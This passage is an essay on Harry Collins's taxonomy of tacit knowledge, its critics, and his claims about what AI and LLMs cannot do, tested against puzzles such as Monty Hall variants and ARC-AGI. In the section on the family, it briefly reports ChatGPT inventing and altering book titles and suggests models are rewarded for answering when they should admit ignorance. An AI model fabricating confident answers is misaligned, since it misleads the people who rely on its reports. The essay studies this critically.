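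Charles Lowney, who reviewed the book for the journal of the Polanyi Society, thought Collins made bodily skill too mechanical. In martial arts, he wrote, a fighter's body may respond creatively and rightly to a blow it has never met. Collins answered that Lowney was trying to fit whole activities into single categories, when most activities involve all three. A fighter could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, Collins said, but that would not be a right move, and the community of fighters decides which moves are right. This accounts for the standard a good move must meet, but it doesn't explain how a trained body finds a new move that meets it, which was what interested Lowney.

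Lowney also defended Polanyi's remark that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", which Collins had called evidently wrong in his book. Collins replied that he had been making a "perhaps ill-advised" joke about the word "unthinkable", since he was thinking about such knowledge at that moment. He agreed that a string is not knowledge until somebody interprets it. On this point he and Polanyi seem to differ only in wording.

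### Tacit for whom?

Taber calls relational tacit knowledge an "interloper". If an expert knows a fact but does not mention it, the fact is explicit for the expert, and the other person is ignorant of it. Soler and Zwart (2013), in *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge*, also question the definition and propose a new name for the category. They find a serious asymmetry between relational knowledge and the other two kinds. They recommend specifying for whom and when knowledge is tacit or explicit and, if it is explicit, in which of Collins's four senses. They add that Collins has no place for tacit knowledge that is both individual and intellectual. A scientist's sense that a discovery is close, which interested Polanyi, might be an example.

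Taber's objection works well against secrets, but less well against habits that nobody has recognised. None of the laser builders who copied a short lead knew that its length mattered, so they were not hiding anything. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, finds it unclear why Collins should speak of knowledge at all if nobody knew about the lead. Collins's general answer is that knowing something means being able to do it, whether or not one knows how one does it. By that test the builders knew how to make a working laser, even though they did not know that the lead had to be short. But Collins defines relational knowledge as something people could tell one another, and that fits this case only after somebody has discovered that the length matters.

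Thornton objects mainly to how Collins uses the word "explicit". If an engineer builds a machine that types, typing becomes explicit in one of Collins's four senses, so what a skilled typist knows becomes less tacit, although nothing about the typist has changed. Thornton calls this "action at a distance". He concludes that Collins is classifying tasks and physical processes rather than the ways people know how to do them. Collins also treats mechanical causes and effects as transformations of strings, and transformation is one of the ways he says something can become explicit, so Thornton finds it hard to see what could remain tacit.

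Collins partly answers this in his reply to Lowney, where he says he should have explained in the book that building a machine makes something explicit only because people can use and interpret the machine. That excludes causes and effects that nobody interprets, but it does not resolve the case of the typist. Collins would probably accept much of Thornton's description of that case, since he thinks it is a mistake to study knowledge through human experience and prefers to treat knowledge as "stuff" that passes between people. Yet he also holds that only humans know anything, and concedes that the two positions are "not quite squared-away". The classification is therefore more convincing as a guide to which abilities people can describe or mechanise than as an account of what it is like to have them.

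The dispute goes back to Wittgenstein's argument about rules. In *Changing Order*, Collins asked how people know that the series 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10, 12, 14. The instruction to go on in the same way allows many continuations, and so does "Add a 2", because someone might write 82, then 822, then 8222. Collins inferred that people must rely on something beyond the stated rule to know how to go on, and he later called this tacit knowledge.

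Thornton thinks this inference misses Wittgenstein's point. Doubt about the series is possible in some circumstances, but it does not follow that people normally have such a doubt, or that something hidden has to remove it. Wittgenstein also wrote that he could give another person any explanation he could give himself. Among people who use road signs, a stop sign simply means stop. Because Collins holds that the sign itself has no meaning, he has to explain why nearly everyone reads it the same way. He says that a string "affords" some interpretations more readily than others, but he calls the term lazy and a "conceptual bandage".

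Collins and Thornton both accept that signs have meaning only where people share a practice of using them. Collins can therefore keep his claim that newcomers must learn the practice, even if Thornton is right. But he would have to give up the idea that every explanation is incomplete without tacit knowledge, and with it one of his older arguments for thinking that everything explicit depends on tacit knowledge.

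### Does a group know anything?

Collins says that collective tacit knowledge is located in society, and he means this fairly literally. The cells of a brain are far apart on the scale of atoms, yet together they make up one brain. He argues that brains linked by speech likewise form one large network, which holds the knowledge of how to speak a language. Each person is a "temporary and leaky repository" who has to keep taking part in society to stay fluent. Collins compares the individual to a parasite feeding on the cultural blood of the group. In his view, only humans can draw on society's knowledge in this way, and he calls this division between humans and everything else, including other animals, Social Cartesianism.

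Taber rejects both images. A parasite is separate from its host and contributes nothing to it, whereas a society consists of its members and would vanish without them. He also thinks the distance between brain cells on an atomic scale is irrelevant, because on their own scale the cells are very closely connected and signals pass between them without interpretation. People, however, have to turn their thoughts into speech or gestures, which others may misread, so the links between brains are intermittent and unreliable. Taber concludes that knowledge exists only in individual minds, though people could not develop most of it without one another. An apprentice can acquire a skill similar to a master's by watching and copying, and Taber sees no need for a collective mind to explain this.

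The philosopher Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating "social" from "collective". He argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting, which is social, and not that a group has knowledge beyond what its members have. He thinks interaction between individuals can explain everything that collective tacit knowledge is meant to explain.

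In his reply to his reviewers, Collins compares the social to gravity as Newton understood it. Nobody could see or touch gravity, and it seemed to act mysteriously at a distance, but its effects were plain. Collins likewise uses the social to explain other things without trying to explain the social itself. This is a reasonable way for a sociologist to work, but Turner and Taber accept the same effects and explain them without a collective knower. The traffic example requires only that riders keep up with conventions that no individual controls, and they would have to do so even if every convention existed only in the heads of the people who follow it.

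Taber also asks why such conventions should be hard to make explicit. If people can detect the cues that tell them how to behave, somebody could in principle identify the cues, write them down and program them into a machine. Collins doubts this because meanings and customs keep changing as people use them, so no fixed table can link strings to meanings as it can link one string to another. A written code of road manners would certainly go out of date and need revising, but that doesn't show that nobody could write it.

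Collins told his reviewers that people cannot make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", by which he meant that small steps from what we now know will not make it possible. He does not claim to have proved that it is impossible. "There is no prophecy in the book", he wrote, adding that some genius might explain the social tomorrow.

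## What did Collins say machines could not acquire, and how have his claims fared?

Collins had been applying his ideas about shared knowledge to computers since the 1980s, when expert systems were the fashionable kind of AI. Programmers interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules for a computer. Collins wrote a small program himself, and a paper he co-wrote on expert systems shared a prize for technical merit at a British conference in 1985.

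In *Artificial Experts* (1990) he argued that such programs fell short of human intelligence because they did not belong to a society. People often have to bend or break a rule, and they know when to do so because they have lived among others who follow it. A program had only the rules that somebody had managed to state. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) describes this method in retrospect as an attempt to capture social life from the outside.

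In the 1990 book, Collins uses a pocket calculator to convert his height of 69 inches to centimetres. At 2.54 centimetres to the inch, the calculator gives 175.26. Nobody's height is that exact, since it changes with each breath and with the state of the hair. Collins reads the answer as 175 without noticing that he has corrected it. Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, calls this "repair", and says that people think calculators are better at arithmetic than they are because people repair the output all the time. A programmer could easily make a calculator round off heights, but somebody would then have to devise a suitable rule for every other use of a number.

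### Six levels and a suitcase

By the time Collins returned to the subject in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), deep learning had largely displaced hand-written rules. A deep-learning system is a network of artificial neurons that adjusts its own connections until its output matches the examples it is given. Collins was impressed that such a system can pick up a changing language from the internet. He even counted the racism and sexism it picks up as a triumph, since they showed some capacity for socialisation. But he thought the machines were still not embedded in social life. He told Justin Richards, in an interview about the book for the British computing society BCS, that a brain can recognise a cricket bat only because it got the idea from a society that has them.

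The book sorts the possible achievements of AI into six levels:

- Level 1, engineered intelligence, covers the controls in washing machines and power stations.
- Level 2, asymmetrical prostheses, covers machines that take over a human job but rely on people to repair what they produce. Collins put Siri and Alexa at the top of this level.
- Level 3, symmetrical culture-consumers, would repair our broken or incomplete speech as well as we repair theirs.
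- Level 4, humanity-challenging culture-consumers, would do the same by broadly the same process as humans.
- Level 5, an autonomous human-like society, would consist of machines that develop a culture of their own, for which Collins thinks they would need human-like bodies.
- Level 6, an autonomous alien society, would be so foreign that nobody would know what questions to ask it.

Collins cared most about the step from level 2 to level 3, which he called huge. His test for whether a machine had reached level 3 was a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He did not consider playing chess an adequate test, and wrote that a level 3 chess program in April 2020 would have made some small talk about the coronavirus before its first move.

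Collins's favourite test used Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small", "it" means the suitcase, but if "small" becomes "big", "it" means the trophy. A translator into French has to know which is meant, because the French words for trophy and suitcase differ in gender. Google Translate got the suitcase version wrong. He called such tests "disenchantment devices" and invited readers to try them on their phones. The book also gives many examples of text editing that a level 3 machine should manage and a level 2 machine could not. Editing is a good test of repair because an editor has to work out from the context what a damaged sentence was meant to say.

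In September 2020 Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had helped to devise the test, told Collins that machines could now solve around 90 per cent of the schemas. People normally get almost all of them right. Collins answered that the result did not affect his argument, since machines still failed on many similar problems, and he attributed the improvement to ad hoc engineering, or "Band-aids". He had always said that the suitcase example stood for an indefinite number of others. But in the same article he called the schema test "decisive", and a test can hardly be decisive only when machines fail it. Machines have also improved at editing. Collins described spell-checkers and predictive text as "clunky toys", but LLMs now routinely make sense of garbled prose.

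Collins told Richards that he did not think AI would reach level 3 "by the current means". He has also said he would be delighted to be wrong, provided the machine passed a hard enough test.

The book's subtitle is *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*. Collins feared brilliant machines less than stupid ones that people treat as unquestionable authorities. He later cited the British Post Office scandal, in which the courts convicted innocent branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software. That software was old and nobody thought it intelligent, so his warning does not depend on which of the six levels AI has reached.

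Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed a sociologist's view of a field with few sociologists, but thought Collins discussed "surrender" too little to justify putting it in the book's title. Psychologists had studied people's excessive deference to computers for years as automation bias, and Collins did not mention their work. Baum also complained that Collins said little about AI techniques, that about half of the book's short bibliography was his own publications, and that he treated AI as a science to perfect when its effects on society mattered more.

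Baum agreed with half of Collins's main argument. He thought deep learning probably could not master language. One of the book's demonstrations put a cricket phrase, "I field at short leg", through Google Translate into another language and back. It came back intact from Hindi or Afrikaans, which are spoken where people play cricket, but came back from French as "I plant with short leg". Baum doubted, however, that a machine would have to take part in society to do better. Most of the specialists in general-purpose AI he had surveyed about ten years earlier thought a connection by text or voice would probably be enough. LLMs are deep-learning systems that learned mainly from text, and their fluency suggests that the specialists were right and that Collins and Baum were too pessimistic about deep learning.

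### From society to the family

In 2024 Collins conceded that LLMs undergo "something much closer to human socialisation" than earlier programs did, and that their success had changed what he needed to criticise. He now divided human socialisation into three stages: small children learn to speak and learn basic moral ideas at home, then they learn to read and write at school, and later they join specialist groups such as a profession. An LLM misses the first stage and starts most of the way through the second, with the written word.

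According to Collins, a system that learns from the whole internet misses the idea of truth. A parent calls a rattle a rattle every time. If the parent called it a dummy one day and a dog the next, the child could not learn to name things and might never learn that there is a stable world to describe. The family can teach this because it is small and keeps most other voices out. The internet has no such filter, so the system is exposed to every opinion at once. Collins imagines a baby born able to read and given only the internet. The baby would be conscious but would still form no stable picture of the world, so he concludes that the problem is the upbringing, not a lack of consciousness.

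Collins thinks developers are trying to make up for the upbringing that models lack. They pay people to rate a model's answers and label offensive text, then train the model on those judgements. He calls this retrospective socialisation and worries about who decides what it contains.

Collins presents his account of the nursery as speculation, and he did not test it. For his main example, he asked ChatGPT who he was. It listed six books as his, but one had the wrong date and a mistake in the title, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. A referee tried a later version, could not reproduce the errors and called the paper outdated. Collins replied that a developer could fix book titles by checking them against a list, and that the referee had not explained how anyone had cured the general tendency to invent things. He admitted that he was not up to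 date with the latest technical work, but argued that outsiders should still say what machines will "never" do without some particular ability, because everybody learns something when a machine proves such a claim wrong.

That is a reasonable defence of criticism from outside, but it makes his account of the cause hard to test. Models may invent book titles because they had no childhood, or because developers reward them for answering when they should admit ignorance. The second explanation does not depend on a theory of the family, and Collins has since moved some way towards it. In June 2026 he, Simon Thorne, Robert Evans and Paul Newbury published a list of 13 kinds of LLM failure, which they trace mainly to the sources of the models' information. Three are failures of reflexivity, in which a model does not assess what it knows before it answers. Four arise from how models interact with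 people, and six are simple technical mistakes. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) explains two terms from the paper. LLMs have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis, and they lack the "classroom sensibility" through which people learn when evidence is sufficient and when to admit they are unsure.

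### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne find another gap at the opposite end of education, in research groups. New scientific ideas begin as talk among a few experts who trust one another, and hardly any of it reaches print at first. The physicists who dismissed a fringe paper on gravitational waves had learned in such groups what to ignore. LLMs take no part in these conversations and work from the written record, so they do well once a subject has settled and people have written down the answers. Collins and Thorne conclude that LLMs seem to get cleverer only because humans do. They also say that they do not deny improvements in the design and training of models, which is hard to reconcile with "only".

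Collins and Thorne draw their evidence from variations on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to show a goat. The contestant should switch to B, because A still has its original one-in-three chance of hiding the car and B now has the other two-thirds. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still advised switching, although the contestant could have seen the car. About a year later, LLMs got this right. Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed Fraser's version online, or that developers had added the answer by hand.

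In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne tried a new version of the Monty Hall problem on 20 LLMs. In this version, survivors of an apocalypse play the game with boxes. A contestant picks box A, the host reveals a goat in box C, and the contestant may switch to box B. All 20 LLMs advised switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a two-thirds chance of containing one. Collins and Thorne then explained the ordinary puzzle to a group of people and asked them about the new version. They received 14 replies and used ten, all of which raised the possibility that the goat was worth more.

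The contrast is striking, but the test was small. Collins and Thorne discarded two replies that gave no reasons and two that disputed the original solution. Even if all four count as failures, ten of 14 people thought of the goat, compared with none of the 20 machines. But the machines were not all independent, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini. "Switch" is also a fair answer for anyone who assumes the aim of the Monty Hall game is to win the car. Two of the people who preferred the goat wrongly put the odds at 50:50.

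Collins and Thorne predicted that LLMs would handle the puzzle differently within a year or two, once people had written about it. But anyone who thinks the models are learning to reason would predict the same, so success on this puzzle could not show which explanation was right. Unpublished puzzles would be a better test, and Collins had already tried one. In his version the doors were opaque, but the goats left droppings as they went in. ChatGPT coped "perfectly", and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

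*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) comes closest to repeating the test with 2026 models. In its version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which a billionaire will pay to recover. The host, who cannot tell the two sheep apart, opens a door and reveals the ordinary one. The host was certain to reveal that sheep if the contestant had picked the billionaire's, but had only an even chance of doing so if the contestant had picked the car, so staying wins two times out of three. Several models wrongly answered "switch". Eight models, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, averaged 0.59 out of 1 on 20 counterintuitive problems and 0.96 on 50 textbook exercises. The best score on the counterintuitive problems was 0.84, by ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning.

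These results support what Collins and Thorne call overshadowing, in which a familiar answer leads a model to miss a change in the question. In one of their examples, GPT-4o replied that a cat had a 50 per cent chance of being alive, although the prompt said that it was dead before it went into the box. Another question of this kind, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, spread online in early 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the first four systems asked all answered "walk", although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven models preferred walking however the question was phrased, and hiding the distance moved every model towards driving.

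The car wash question also gives some evidence against Collins and Thorne. Christopher Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, put it to commercial chatbots in May. Every GPT model he tried failed with its reasoning mode off, and all but one passed with it on. No new human writing had appeared between the two answers, so step-by-step reasoning must have made the difference. Horrocks scored single runs, and on some other systems reasoning did not help or even led the model away from the right answer. Still, something other than new human writing can improve a model's answers.

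Questions from the research frontier are closer to what Collins and Thorne have in mind. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of LLMs to write up an imaginary detection by LIGO of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of ten. Only one or two objected that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none mentioned that the frequency would be too low for LIGO to detect. Overlooking the frequency problem may well show what outsiders miss. But the limit on neutron stars is in textbooks, so overlooking it does not show the same thing, and the models seem simply to have accepted the premise in the prompt.

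Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, agrees with Collins that LLMs lack something human, but he thinks it depends on having a body. He thinks LLMs do capture "cultural intelligence" from text, and that they may recommend glue on pizza because they have never tasted glue. Collins considers bodies much less important. Progress in robotics does not contradict his view, because he has long held that machines can in principle reproduce bodily skill.

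### Answers that nobody had written down

Collins and Thorne's strongest claim, near the end of their paper, is that "LLMs fail" when somebody asks a new kind of question that the written record does not discuss. They accept that LLMs have reached the level of a PhD student in searching the literature, but not in original thought.

Mathematics is a good test of this. Avena and colleagues doubt that LLMs genuinely reason about probability, but they cite several contributions that LLMs have made to mathematical research. One is an OpenAI preprint of May 2026, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*. It concerns a question Paul Erdős raised in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

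This does not strictly refute the claim about new questions, because mathematicians had been writing about unit distances for 80 years. But it counts against the idea that LLMs only catch up with what people have already worked out, since a contribution to research has to contain something nobody had written down before.

Collins and Thorne reply that if computers contribute new knowledge to a field, the field must be close to hypernormal science, Collins's term for a science so settled in its methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology, where researchers agree on procedures by the time they finish a PhD. Mathematics fits part of this description very well, especially when mathematicians write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The rules are fixed, and nobody has to persuade a sceptical colleague that a step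 is valid.

The rest of the description fits badly. Collins and Thorne say that only time and resources limit hypernormal science, "not the need for creativity". Few mathematicians would say that of their own research. If a field counts as hypernormal whenever a machine succeeds in it, no success could count against the claim. The reply therefore works only if the part about creativity is dropped and the claim becomes that machines can make discoveries where there is a fixed way to check the answer. That is narrower than what Collins and Thorne claimed, but more plausible.

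The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, come closer to being new kinds of questions. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent, much as Collins and Thorne would have expected. That December, the organisers of the ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 per cent on puzzles they had not published. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the published puzzles, and written discussion may have helped, but o3 still had to work out the rule behind each new puzzle. So later LLMs may be able to answer a kind of question that earlier ones could not, even when the answers to particular examples have not been published.

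Each puzzle has a definite answer, however, so it is more like chess than a scientific dispute. Collins and Thorne find it hardest to see what computers could contribute to subjects like the science of Covid lockdowns, where the answer depends partly on what people will put up with and what they value. A disputed experiment poses a similar difficulty. A computer can check a proof because mathematicians agree on what a valid step is, but no program could have checked Weber's detector that way while physicists were still arguing about what it should find.
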